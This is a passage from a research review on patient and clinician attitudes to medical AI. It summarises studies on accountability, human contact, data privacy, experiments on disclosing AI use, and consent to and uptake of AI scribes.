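Doctors do not always know their patients well. One of the Irish participants has a fifteen-minute appointment once a year with a consultant who works from paper notes, and has to start from the beginning each time. Another saw three specialists, who treated each problem separately and missed the syndrome behind them all. That participant thought AI might have made the connection. According to Buck and colleagues, a German GP's contact with a patient lasts 7.6 minutes on average. Knowing the patient is therefore a much stronger reason to give the final say to a family doctor of twenty years than to a specialist the patient has just met.

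The clinicians in the heart study also trusted their own judgement more. They described patients whose scans the AI had rated normal or low risk, but who turned out to have serious coronary disease after further tests. One said the reverse had never happened. But the clinicians always acted on their own reading, so a patient they wrongly judged healthy was less likely to have the test that would have exposed the mistake. Their experience gave them reason to distrust this software, but it is weak evidence that they missed nothing.

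One patient asked what should happen if the professional "isn't actually the best at their job", and whether the AI should be able to overrule that person or force a review by someone else. A forced review would keep the final say with a human, but not with a single doctor. Surveys have rarely offered this option.

### Answering for mistakes

A participant in an American focus group said of the doctor's duty to check, "The AI is not responsible; that's just a tool." Some patients in the review by Mundzic and colleagues also believed that physicians try to avoid mistakes because their reputation is at stake. These patients want someone to blame for mistakes, and they want the person making the decision to have something to lose.

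A more accurate AI would make fewer mistakes, but someone would still have to answer for each one. A better explained AI could help investigators trace a mistake to bad data, faulty software or a clinician's misjudgement, and Hou and colleagues propose dividing liability along those lines. Neither improvement would make anyone responsible, but a change in the law could. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a study of German GP trainees, one trainee would consider sharing responsibility if a manufacturer gave a 99% probability that an answer was correct and accepted legal liability for it. A company could compensate a patient, so the need for someone to answer for mistakes does not strictly require a human decision-maker. But a company probably has less to lose from one mistake than a doctor does, which may still trouble patients.

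GPs also worry about their own liability. One British GP wrote "who will take the blame????" in comments collected for *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*. Another expected patients to sue when a doctor had not ordered tests that ChatGPT suggested. In 2020, some of the German GPs had hoped instead that the AI's records would help them defend a decision in court. Both could be right, depending on whether the doctor followed the advice.

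The German trainees agreed that "The LLM [large language model] said so" could not justify a medical decision. But they also described relief at having its support, and some feared that doctors would come to feel less responsible. The patients' argument assumes that a doctor who is responsible for a decision will check it carefully. But a doctor can be legally liable and still check badly, and whether reviewers catch AI errors has to be tested in experiments. *Artificial intelligence in primary care*, a review, also warns that the time spent verifying AI-written text may offset the time it saves.

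### Human contact

Foresman and colleagues asked their 17 participants to rate their comfort with five situations from 1 (least comfortable) to 5 (most comfortable).

| Situation | Who makes the medical judgement | Average comfort |
|---|---|---|
| An AI scribe writes the notes at a check-up | The doctor | 4.24 |
| AI finds a slipped disc that a radiologist missed | The radiologist, who confirms it | 4.00 |
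| AI suggests an HIV test from the patient's history | The clinician, who offers the test | 3.94 |
| A chatbot reviews the patient's records and offers opinions | No clinician is involved | 3.68 |
| An AI-generated human figure tells the patient by video that they have diabetes | The physician, who made the diagnosis but is absent | 1.68 |

Participants were least comfortable with the situation in which a physician had already made the diagnosis. The chatbot, which gave its opinions with no clinician in between, scored two points higher for comfort. Foresman and colleagues conclude that comfort falls as AI replaces human interaction, but both the chatbot and the video figure speak directly to the patient. The seriousness of the news probably matters too. One participant accepted AI for follow-up questions, while another did not want AI to tell them about a brain tumour. With only 17 participants,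 11 of whom had postgraduate degrees, the small differences among the top four situations mean little.

The need for human contact is a reason to have a person present, but that person need not be the one who decides. A nurse could sit with a patient and explain a decision that AI had made. An AI that was more accurate or could explain itself would not meet this need. Patients in the German focus groups rejected AI for psychotherapy and for telling people that they are seriously ill. Physicians in *Physicians’ attitudes and acceptance towards artificial intelligence in medical care*, also from Germany, had similar doubts about psychotherapy. One GP told Buck and colleagues that patients "want to be touched", and others said that some lonely older patients make appointments mainly for the company.

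Some people prefer to avoid human contact. In a study that Hou and colleagues reviewed, British Bangladeshis who discussed a translation and symptom-checking app valued being able to raise sensitive matters anonymously. Some German patients thought AI could help people who are afraid or ashamed to speak to a physician. A few of the Irish participants already used ChatGPT for encouragement when nobody else was available.

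### Keeping doctors' skills

Patients in the heart study worried about over-reliance on AI much more than the clinicians and developers did. They asked what a hospital would do if the system crashed or criminals attacked it, and wanted doctors to keep the ability to diagnose without it. An Irish participant compared the risk to the loss of mental arithmetic after calculators arrived. A more accurate AI could increase this worry, because doctors would have less reason to question it and less practice working without it.

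Doctors also have a personal interest in staying in charge. Half of the 18 German GPs feared that AI would take over some of their tasks, and one thought that many doctors would see it as an attack on their vanity. The GPs also feared that an AI's suggestion would stop them from considering other diagnoses, which is a reason to keep AI out of a decision rather than to supervise it. Self-interest can't be the only reason people want human control, since patients, who have no job to protect, give many of the same reasons.

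### What people say about their data

Human supervision doesn't resolve worries about data, because a clinician who checks every output can't stop a hospital from selling records or a thief from stealing them. In the American session, one participant asked how the scribe's database was encrypted, and another wanted to review the note before it entered the chart. The German patients feared that their data would be traded. They also wanted non-profit organisations to develop medical AI, because they suspected companies would favour profitable treatments.

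Some fears are specific to a patient's circumstances. An Irish participant worried that an insurer could learn from genetic data that someone would fall ill in their forties, and then charge them more. Another recalled a cyberattack that left a hospital with one working computer while their daughter was a patient there. *AI and Patient Trust in Health Care* (Jackson, 2026) gives some support to such fears, citing 772 breaches of health care data in 2025, the most of any year so far.

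All ten patients in a Danish study that Mundzic and colleagues reviewed were willing to share data for AI in general practice, but they were warier about sensitive details, such as mental illness or early retirement. They were more comfortable sharing if their own records were unremarkable, so patients with the most sensitive records may be the least willing to share them.

A few people had acted on their concerns about data security. Clinicians in the heart study said the very few patients who refused to join the trial did so for this reason, and some who joined still disliked their data leaving the hospital, even without their names. One German GP gave up an AI tool because it was slow and because of doubts about data security. British GPs commenting in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care* worried about third parties gaining access to patients' data, and one who wanted AI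 to take notes said privacy and security made this difficult.

Besides the patients who trust the hospital or are resigned to breaches, some are indifferent. One of the 12 English patients interviewed for *Artificial intelligence machine learning-driven outpatient appointment management* would not have minded if his data had gone "halfway round the world". Only two were worried, and they talked about lost data and hackers in general rather than about AI.

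Most of the 12 had not realised that the system was managing their appointments, so their calm is weak evidence of how they would react to a clear explanation. Appointment times are also less sensitive than a diagnosis. Telling patients about AI would not always give them a choice. Jackson points out that a patient can refuse an AI scribe, but a hospital may be unable to switch off AI in its back-office systems for one person.

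## Experiments that change what patients are told

Interviews show why people say they want a person in charge, but not how much each reason would matter if a hospital offered them an AI tool. Experimenters can measure that by changing one fact in a description of the tool and comparing people's answers.

### How random assignment isolates one fact

Suppose 1,000 people rate a family doctor after reading an advertisement, and a random half of them see a version with the added line "uses AI for diagnosis". Because the split is random, the two halves should be alike in age, health and opinion of computers, apart from chance differences whose likely size statisticians can calculate. If the ratings differ by more than that, the line caused the difference.

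Researchers often report the size of such a difference as Cohen's d:

d = (average in one group − average in the other) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far individual answers spread around the average. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At 0.2, a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the lower-scoring group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

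One study can also vary several facts. If each fact appears in a random half of the descriptions, independently of the others, its effect is the average difference in patients' answers between descriptions with it and those without it.

These experiments measure the effect of describing a practice to people, which may differ from the effect of the practice itself. Being told that a clinician checks the AI would reassure people just as much if the clinician signed everything without reading it.

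### What sways people about an AI device

Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, tested labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to blood clots. They recruited 340 American adults from a registry of people who volunteer for health studies. Each participant saw 16 pairs of labels and, for each pair, picked the app they would trust more and the app they would be more likely to use. The table shows how much each change to a label raised the probability of picking that app, in percentage points.

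| Change to the label | Trust | Use in own care |
|---|---|---|
| Says that a clinician verifies the results | +15.5 | +17.9 |
| Says that a regulator approved the device | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Gives high accuracy instead of low | +16.6 | +14.9 |
| States the benefit over usual care | +14.1 | +15.6 |
| Shares data only if the patient opts in, not unless they opt out | +9.0 | +10.9 |
| Says that medical experts endorse it | +7.3 | +9.0 |
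| Reports external instead of internal validation | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| Promises proactive instead of reactive safety checks | +0.1 | +0.7 |

The margins of error are about 2 to 3.5 points, so the order among the top four is uncertain. Privacy ranked lower partly because of the study's design. Every label included a data policy, so participants compared one policy with another, but they compared a clinician's review with no mention of review. A label that offered no privacy protection might have reduced preference for the device by far more than 11 points. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that phrases such as "deidentified data" reassured participants that basic protections were in place, especially as their own provider had recommended the device in the scenario.

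In a separate part of the survey, participants rated four labels one at a time, which is closer to real life, where a doctor usually offers one device. Regulatory approval, high accuracy and clinician oversight again made them more willing to use the device, multiplying the odds of a higher rating by 1.73, 1.59 and 1.47, respectively. About 72% of all ratings were "likely" or "very likely" to use the device, so the odds ratio for oversight corresponds very roughly to a rise from 68% to 76%. That is less than half the 18 points that oversight added in the paired choices, where differences between two labels are hard to miss. The added benefit over usual care had no detectable effect on these ratings.

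Oversight raised the probability of choosing a device for one's own care by 30 percentage points among participants aged 55 and over, and by 13 or 14 points among younger ones. Only 28% of the sample was 55 or over, and 78% had at least a bachelor's degree, so oversight may matter more in a typical heart clinic than it did on average in this sample. Mentioning oversight also made people less inclined to seek a second opinion, which is a benefit only if the clinician's review is good.

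Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, gave a similar choice to 3,000 American adults in December 2024. In the scenario, a booth photographs a rash and an AI makes an initial diagnosis. Each respondent made six choices, each between two versions of the visit. A clinician's presence raised the probability of choosing a visit by 18.4 percentage points. Approval by the Food and Drug Administration and certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known American hospital, each added 11.1 points, and certification by a local hospital added 7.8.

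The largest effect was 32.5 points, for AI that performs better than a specialist. The baseline was AI that performs worse than a general practitioner, which no hospital should offer. AI that performs as well as a general practitioner already gained 19.1 points over that baseline, so going from there to better than a specialist added 13.4 points, less than having a clinician in the room did.

When only one of the two visits had a clinician, respondents must have chosen that visit about 68% of the time. In nearly a third of these choices, therefore, they gave up the clinician for some other advantage. They were told only that a clinician was "present", not that the clinician would check the diagnosis, so some may just have wanted a person to talk to.

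Respondents preferred AI trained on data representative of the population to AI with no stated training data, by 11.9 points. But they did not prefer AI with no stated training data to AI trained on disproportionately white, male and wealthy patients. Perhaps they assumed the worst when given no information, or did not see why the training data would matter for their rash.

### The same advice under different labels

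Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that people were less likely to use health care from a machine than from a person, and would pay less for it. In one test, 26% signed up for a diagnosis by AI and 40% for one by a health care provider, according to *Patients’ Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care*. Longoni and colleagues attributed the resistance to "uniqueness neglect", people's belief that a machine cannot take account of their individual characteristics. German and American patients also raised this concern in interviews. They found stronger resistance among people who thought of themselves as more unusual, and none when the AI only supported a human provider's decision.

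In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) ran two experiments with 2,280 people. Everyone read the same four answers to patients' questions, on subjects such as giving up smoking and acid reflux. ChatGPT had drafted the answers and a physician had edited them, but the researchers attributed them at random to a physician, an AI, or the two together.

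People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when the label mentioned AI, with effects of roughly 0.2 to 0.3. In the second experiment, they were also less willing to follow it. Advice labelled as coming from AI and a doctor did no better than advice labelled as coming from AI alone, which seems to contradict the finding that resistance disappears when AI plays a supporting role. The results may differ because of who takes the lead. Longoni and colleagues described a human making the decision with support from AI, while participants in the second 2024 experiment were told the advice came from a chatbot whose answers a doctor had revised and supplemented.

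Participants could also save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. About 19% did so after reading "physician" answers, 19% after "AI" answers and 23% after answers credited to both. These differences could be due to chance, and lower ratings did not make people less likely to save the link.

Later label experiments found effects in the same direction but of different sizes. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* cites nine studies of emotional support, with 6,282 people, in which identical AI-written replies seemed more empathic when credited to humans. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a 2026 experiment, found that people considered advice more credible when it came from a licensed nurse than from an AI. But whether the advice matched their intuitions mattered more, whoever gave it.

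The gap was much larger when AI took over a conversation. In *Is Consent-GPT valid?*, 374 participants judged a pre-surgery consent discussion. Of those who judged a discussion with the treating surgeon, 88.7% strongly agreed that it was satisfactory, compared with 81.7% for a junior doctor and 45.5% for an AI system. Advice on acid reflux only provides information, but someone about to have an operation may also want to meet the person responsible for it.

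### AI replies to patients' messages

People often rate AI-written answers well when they aren't told who wrote them. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, a 2024 study, found an average satisfaction of 3.96 for AI answers and 3.05 for clinicians' answers. The AI answers were nearly six times as long, and people were also more satisfied with clinicians' answers when they were longer.

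Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, separated the effect of a reply's text from the effect of its stated author. In late 2023, they surveyed a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system in North Carolina, and 1,455 of its 2,511 members responded. Each member could judge three replies, to a refill request, a question about a side effect, and a question about a possible cancer on a scan. Physicians wrote some of the replies, and the language model GPT-3.5 wrote the others, which two physicians checked and barely changed. Each reply was randomly shown with a statement that its author was human, a statement that its author was AI, or no statement, so some statements were deliberately false.

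| Comparison | Difference in satisfaction (5-point scale) | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| AI text against human text | +0.30 | 85.0% against 75.6% |
| AI statement against human statement | −0.13 | 78.0% against 82.0% |
| AI statement against no statement | −0.09 | 78.0% against 81.0% |

The AI's text also made patients feel more cared for, by 0.43 points. There was no sign that the drop in satisfaction from saying AI wrote the reply depended on who had actually written it or on how serious the topic was. If the two effects add up, an AI reply labeled as AI would score 0.17 points higher on satisfaction than a human reply that names its human author (0.30 − 0.13), so a clinic that used good AI drafts and said so would come out slightly ahead.

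Messages with a statement that a person wrote them scored about the same as messages with no statement, which suggests that patients assume a person wrote a message unless the clinic says otherwise. If so, patients who receive an AI-written message without disclosure will wrongly believe that a person wrote it. Cavalier and colleagues also asked 893 of the members to rank five ways of disclosing AI. The most popular, ranked first by 33%, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated ..." Patients may like this wording because it keeps the doctor as author, but it is close to misleading when the doctor barely edited the draft.

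The committee's members were volunteers who already took part in surveys, and those who replied were older and better educated than those who did not. A real draft is most likely to go wrong by giving advice that does not suit the patient's case, and respondents could not check for this because they were judging replies to invented messages.

### How people judge doctors who use AI

In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025), 1,276 American adults rated invented advertisements for family doctors. Some advertisements did not mention AI, and others said the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. The table gives the average ratings on a five-point scale.

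| Rating | No mention | Administrative AI | Diagnostic AI | Therapeutic AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| Willingness to make an appointment | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

Every mention of AI lowered every rating, with effects between 0.16 and 0.41. The effects did not differ significantly between the three kinds of AI, although the polls found people much more relaxed about AI in paperwork than in diagnosis. An advertisement may blur this distinction because a doctor who promotes AI seems to be emphasizing it, whatever its use.

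The follow-up, *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (Reis, Choi and colleagues, 2026), compared doctors who use AI for diagnosis and treatment with doctors who "never" use it. The 1,030 American participants rated the AI users as less warm and less competent and were less willing to book with them. A rough conversion of the published statistics puts the effect on booking at about 0.56, larger than in the earlier experiment. Part of the increase may come from the comparison, since people who dislike AI could be drawn to a doctor who "never" uses it more than to one whose AI use isn't mentioned.

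The penalty was about the same whatever the doctor's age, sex or race. It was larger among participants under 45 on nearly every measure. The researchers had not planned this age comparison in advance, but Pew also found greater discomfort among young adults in 2026, which makes a chance result less likely.

In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, 276 clinicians also rated an imaginary physician's clinical skill lower when the physician used generative AI. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.93 for a physician who didn't use it, 4.99 for one who used it to verify a decision, and 3.79 for one who relied on it as the main tool for making decisions.

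*Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust* reports that Republicans' average intention to seek help from a doctor was 0.56 when the doctor did not use AI and 0.32 when the doctor did. Whether the doctor used it moderately or extensively made no significant difference.

What the AI does and when the doctor consults it can matter more. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, had 489 people in Germany imagine four eye examinations. Average trust in the decision, on a seven-point scale, was 5.28 in the group whose doctor worked without AI and 5.37 in the group where the AI highlighted features of the retinal image. It was 5.00 in a third group, where the AI also suggested a diagnosis.

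A second experiment, with 570 people, varied when the doctor saw the AI's output. When the doctor looked at the image and the output together, a diagnostic suggestion lowered trust by 0.64 points compared with highlighting. The gap shrank to about 0.18 points and was no longer statistically significant when the doctor assessed the image independently first. Participants in the first experiment had asked for this order in their own words because they feared that a wrong suggestion would sway the doctor. The participants were about 25 years old on average and mostly part-time students, so the size of the effect may differ among older patients.

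In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026) measured trust in a doctor's advice separately from the intention to follow it. In mid-2024, they asked 1,185 American adults about six situations, such as whether to have a lung biopsy, with advice from a doctor alone, a doctor using a simple risk calculator, or a doctor using AI. The odds of trusting the advice were about 2.3 times as high for the doctor alone as for the doctor using AI, but the odds of intending to follow it were almost the same, with a ratio of about 1.05. The German participants in the first experiment were also about as willing to follow the doctor's advice with AI as without it.

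Wording may explain part of the trust gap in the American study. Participants read beforehand that AI "cannot always explain the rules it used". The trust statement also named both the doctor and the AI, so someone could disagree with it while still trusting the doctor.

### Algorithm aversion in medicine

Algorithm aversion, in the strict sense, is a reluctance to rely on a program's judgement even when it is more accurate than a person's. Most label experiments do not test it, because they hold quality constant. When the program and the doctor are equally good, preferring the doctor may be reasonable, since the doctor can answer questions and take responsibility.

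Longoni and colleagues reported in 2019 that people were less sensitive to differences in performance when the provider was automated. Critics reanalysed the data and concluded that people preferred the human only when the two had equal records, and clearly chose the AI when it had the better one. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute* (2020) that they had claimed only that people resist AI when all else is equal, and that this resistance is one consideration among several. On that reading, good enough performance can outweigh the resistance.

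Experiments that state the AI's advantage support the milder reading. In the 2023 experiment *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, 47.1% of American respondents chose an AI clinic over a human doctor. Telling people that studies had proved the AI more accurate than specialists made the odds of choosing it 1.48 times as high, which would raise a group's share from 45% to about 55%. A family doctor's recommendation made the odds 1.25 times as high. Many people who were told the AI was better still chose the human doctor, either because they remained averse to AI or because they did not believe the claim.

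People may also value explanations differently once they know how much accuracy they would lose to get them. Hekler and Buettner describe a British citizens' jury, a panel that hears evidence before deciding, in which 86% to 92% preferred a more accurate system to a more explainable one in health care. The COMFORT respondents, who mostly preferred explainable AI, did not have this information.

Other results do not point to aversion. In *Algorithm, expert, or both?*, people were more likely to move their own predictions towards the AI's on medical questions than on sport. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants rated low-accuracy AI answers about as trustworthy as doctors' answers (4.06 and 3.85, a difference that could be due to chance). Such overtrust is arguably more dangerous than aversion.

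Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants across two decades. Most of the results presumably concern consumer products and services as well as medicine. The average effect was −0.21, a small aversion to AI. They argue that responses to AI are changing quickly and that the aversion is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a second meta-analysis, of more than 160 studies, which found that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment. Patients often feel they need personal treatment. This would explain why they accept AI that reads a scan more readily than AI that discusses an operation, and why claims of accuracy alone do not persuade everyone.

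### Consent to a scribe as patients learn more

Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, surveyed 103 patients at NYU Langone, a New York health system, who reported having had a visit with an AI scribe. After a brief description of the technology, 84 (81.6%) agreed to its use, but only 57 (55.3%) did after a longer one that covered the AI's features, data storage and the role of companies. At least 27 people, about a third of those who had first agreed, changed their minds.

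The researchers did not assign the descriptions at random, and they do not claim a causal effect. Some patients may have taken the second, longer description as a hint that something was wrong. Others may have stuck to their first answer for consistency, which would understate the fall. Randomly assigning each patient to read only one version would remove both problems.

The longer description also bundled several facts together, so it is unclear which one changed people's minds. The most likely is the companies' role, since 59.2% of the patients did not want the vendor to have their data. Nearly all said that where the audio goes and who can access it were important to their decision.

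Patients' answers also depended on the subject of the visit. Most (63.1%) said a scribe would not change how they behaved at a routine physical examination, but 35.0% said they would hold back when discussing mental health, 40.8% sexual health and 51.5% illegal activity. A patient who agrees to a scribe and then leaves out a symptom may be worse off than one who refuses the scribe.

### The disclosure dilemma

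Large majorities of patients and the public say they want to know when AI is used in their care. Yet disclosure can lower their trust in the advice, their opinion of the doctor and their willingness to agree. A hospital that wants satisfied patients therefore has a motive to disclose as little as possible.

Cavalier and colleagues argue against not telling patients about the use of AI, an option that could be defended on the ground that disclosure upsets people for no medical benefit. They say that patients have a right to information relevant to their care, and that hiding it would deepen the imbalance of power between patient and clinician. In their data, patients who were told nothing also seemed to assume that the doctor wrote the message, which is a further reason to disclose.

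Another option is to disclose the use of AI and accept a drop in satisfaction or agreement, which may be small. In the Duke experiment, disclosure lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points, and more than three-quarters of patients were satisfied with the replies that carried an AI statement. The effect was much larger for scribes, but the fall in agreement is not obviously a loss. The 27 patients who changed their minds would otherwise have agreed to something they did not want once they understood it, which consent is meant to prevent.

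Lower trust is harmful only if the tool deserves more. People who rate inaccurate AI answers as highly as doctors' answers would benefit from being more cautious, but a bare label lowers trust in good and bad advice alike. Warnings are not dependable either. *But it sounded confident*, a 2026 experiment, found that disclaimers on chatbot advice had mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion.

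A more promising reply is to tell patients more than "we use AI". The device experiments suggest that it helps to say who checks the output, who approved the tool, how well it performs and what it adds to ordinary care. *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* tested prototypes of a short, standard label. Participants valued accuracy, regulatory approval and candour about limitations, and some expected their clinician to go through the label with them. The German experiments suggest also telling patients that the doctor reached a judgement before seeing the AI's, if that is true. These statements raise trust whether or not the oversight works, so a hospital that makes them has to make sure the oversight works.

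Another option, particularly for scribes, is to change when patients are asked. One physician at NYU Langone asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" Lawrence and colleagues propose informing patients through the patient website or front desk before the visit, then briefly confirming consent in the room. They also suggest partial consent, so that a patient could accept the scribe for a check-up but not for a discussion of mental health. Cavalier and colleagues raise the possibility of letting each patient choose whether to be told about AI at all, which would respect individual preferences but be hard to run.

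Cavalier and colleagues think that patients may get used to AI-written replies. The larger penalty among people under 45 is evidence that familiarity alone may not be enough, because younger adults are likely to have used AI the most. *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?* argues that disclosure should be "policy, not etiquette" and that researchers should measure its effect on trust over time. A fixed policy would at least prevent clinicians from disclosing only when they expect a favourable reaction. Some of the NYU Langone clinicians relied on a "gut feeling" about which patients would dislike the scribe.

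### What hypothetical scenarios cannot show

Readers of an advertisement know almost nothing about the doctor except the line on AI, so that line affects their opinion more than it would in a clinic. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, focus group members generally said that their opinion of their own doctor would not change if the doctor used AI. People can misjudge their own reactions, but participants in most of these experiments were judging doctors they did not know, and years of good care could plausibly matter more to a patient than one sentence about AI.

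These experiments also depend on participants noticing the sentence about AI. Reis and colleagues dropped 14% of their 2026 sample for misremembering the advertisements, and Schaffernak and colleagues dropped about a third of their second sample, mostly for misremembering how the doctor had used AI. The main results held when the researchers included the people who failed these memory checks. Patients who are ill or anxious may miss a line about AI far more often, and so be neither informed nor deterred by it.

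Participants' choices in a hypothetical scenario have no consequences for them. They can say they would refuse an AI scribe without having to refuse one in front of a doctor, and few patients in real clinics refuse. Someone who distrusts an AI-supported recommendation may still have the biopsy because they fear cancer. These studies also record each participant's reaction on a single day, so they cannot show whether trust recovers after ten accurate notes or collapses after one bad mistake.

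Field experiments could answer some of this. Zhu and colleagues point out that changing the accuracy figures on a real device's label would deceive patients. A hospital could instead randomise truthful notices. For example, it could send half its patients a full description of the scribe a week before the visit and give the other half the same description at check-in, then count how many in each group refuse the scribe, how many cancel and how many later complain that nobody told them.

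## What patients and clinicians do when AI is in use

In Ohio State's 2024 poll, about 30% of American adults did not say they were comfortable with AI taking notes during an appointment. But when doctors in a UCLA trial asked their own patients for permission to use an AI scribe, fewer than 10% declined, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. UCLA's patients don't represent the whole country and may like AI more than the average American does. Even so, some patients probably agree in the clinic to something they would object to in a poll. Many clinicians also praise AI scribes but use them at only a third of their visits.

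### Asking permission to record

Doctors in the UCLA trial had to tell patients about the recording and get their spoken consent, and researchers tracked refusals, according to BiotechHunter's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribe Technologies*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. The Permanente Medical Group, whose doctors treat Kaiser Permanente's patients in Northern California, also put up posters and offered a one-page handout, according to the American Medical Association's *AI scribe saves doctors an hour at the keyboard every day*. Lawrence and colleagues cite a refusal rate of under 0.5% at Kaiser.

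Doctors themselves usually have to ask patients during the visit for consent to use an AI scribe. Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, studied 17 family doctors in the Toronto area in late 2024. They shadowed 5 at work and had the other 12 talk through their routine. Fifteen of the 17 described explaining the scribe and getting consent as a burden. One doctor at a rural walk-in clinic needed two to five minutes of a 10- to 15-minute visit to explain it to a new patient, and could not fully answer patients' questions about where the data went.

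*Ambient scribe in general practice* (van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues, 2026) followed 12 Dutch GPs and GPs in training who were new to ambient scribes. Some said they usually did not explain the tool to patients because it would take extra time. Most patients did not notice the microphone or the software, although the study required their informed consent.

Other doctors choose whom to ask. One of the Toronto doctors did not mention the scribe in very sensitive appointments with patients she had never used it with, to avoid adding to their stress. Some of the New York clinicians in the scribe consent study were also selective. This is considerate, but it lowers the recorded refusal rate. Suppose a doctor sees 100 patients and doesn't offer the scribe to the 10 most likely to object. If 2 of the other 90 refuse, the recorded rate is about 2%. If 6 of the 10 would also have refused,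 the rate for all 100 would have been 8%.

Counting refusals at the start of the visit also misses patients who change their minds or hold things back. Seven of the 17 Toronto doctors suspected that patients withheld information because of the AI scribe. One patient agreed to it and later asked the doctor to turn it off. Another did not want a recording of a very sensitive matter even after his doctor promised to delete it. The doctor thought the patient objected to anyone else writing an account of him, which better data security would not have changed.

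### Trust, haste or not understanding

Patients might agree because they trust the doctor, because the visit is short and refusing is awkward, or because they don't know what they are agreeing to.

| Why patients agree | What should follow | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| They trust the doctor | Well-informed patients still agree | Many Dutch patients said they trusted their GP and the health system with their data |
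| They are in a hurry | More refuse when asked in advance | Doctors describe the time pressure, but nobody has compared refusals |
| They don't understand | More refuse when told more | Agreement in New York fell from 81.6% to 55.3% with a fuller description |

The New York study comes closest to separating the explanations, because trust in the doctor should have been the same before and after the longer description. It suggests that limited understanding explains much of the agreement, but its patients were answering a survey without a doctor present. Trust still mattered to many of them, and one of their doctors said patients with whom he had a good rapport told him, "Anything to help you, Doc."

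The Dutch interviews show that patients can be both trusting and uninformed. A patient who trusts her GP has less reason to ask what the microphone is for, so her trust may be why she doesn't know. A clinic could ask a sample of patients, as they leave, whether the doctor used AI and where the recording goes. If patients who answer correctly are no more likely to refuse the next time, refusals are probably not low because patients lack understanding.

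Some people will refuse AI however well a clinic explains it. *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*, a 2026 study, found respondents who opposed AI whatever the circumstances. It recommends asking for consent again at later visits and separately for specific uses, and monitoring trends in refusals. Asking more often would give patients more control but take up more of the time that an AI scribe is supposed to save.

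### What patients say after the visit

Van Linschoten and colleagues compared 264 visits without a scribe and 271 visits in the period when the GPs had one. Patients' questionnaire ratings did not differ between the two periods on any of five measures, which included communication and their feelings after the consultation. In interviews, a few patients said that the GP had made more eye contact, but most had noticed no change. The GPs said this was because they had barely typed during visits before.

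The result was more favourable at Singapore General Hospital, which built its own scribe. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* reports that 69.2% of 39 patients surveyed after a visit with the scribe felt the doctor focused on them more. Those patients had to compare the visit with their memory of earlier ones, and asking whether the doctor paid more attention is a leading question. The Dutch design avoids these problems by comparing ratings from two sets of patients. Scribes may help more where doctors type a lot, but a sample of 39 is too small to establish that.

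Most of the Dutch patients and GPs thought an AI scribe could make it harder to talk about subjects such as domestic violence, addiction or mental health, but most patients said it had not held them back. A few already found psychological problems hard to discuss and thought the scribe might make it slightly harder. The 48 people interviewed were volunteers, many of them well educated, and a patient who had kept quiet about violence at home would be unlikely to volunteer.

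### How often clinicians switch the scribe on

Clinicians who have an AI scribe leave it off at most visits. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a UCLA trial in which doctors could use either Microsoft's scribe or Nabla's. Consultant360, a medical news site, describes a similar trial in Wisconsin. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) covers a Stanford emergency department where doctors were free to choose.

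| Where | Visits or notes | Share with the scribe |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA, Microsoft's scribe | 24,696 visits | 33.5% |
| UCLA, Nabla's scribe | 23,653 visits | 29.5% |
| Wisconsin | 71,487 notes | 38% |
| Stanford emergency department | 10,344 visits | 18.2% |

Patients' refusals can't explain these figures. Even if UCLA patients had refused at 10% of all visits, doctors with Microsoft's scribe would have asked at no more than 44% of visits. Use was also low at five American hospitals, where only 32% of the clinicians who adopted a scribe used it at more than half of their visits, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*. Of the British GPs surveyed for *Ambient AI in primary care*, 46% neither used a scribe nor planned to.

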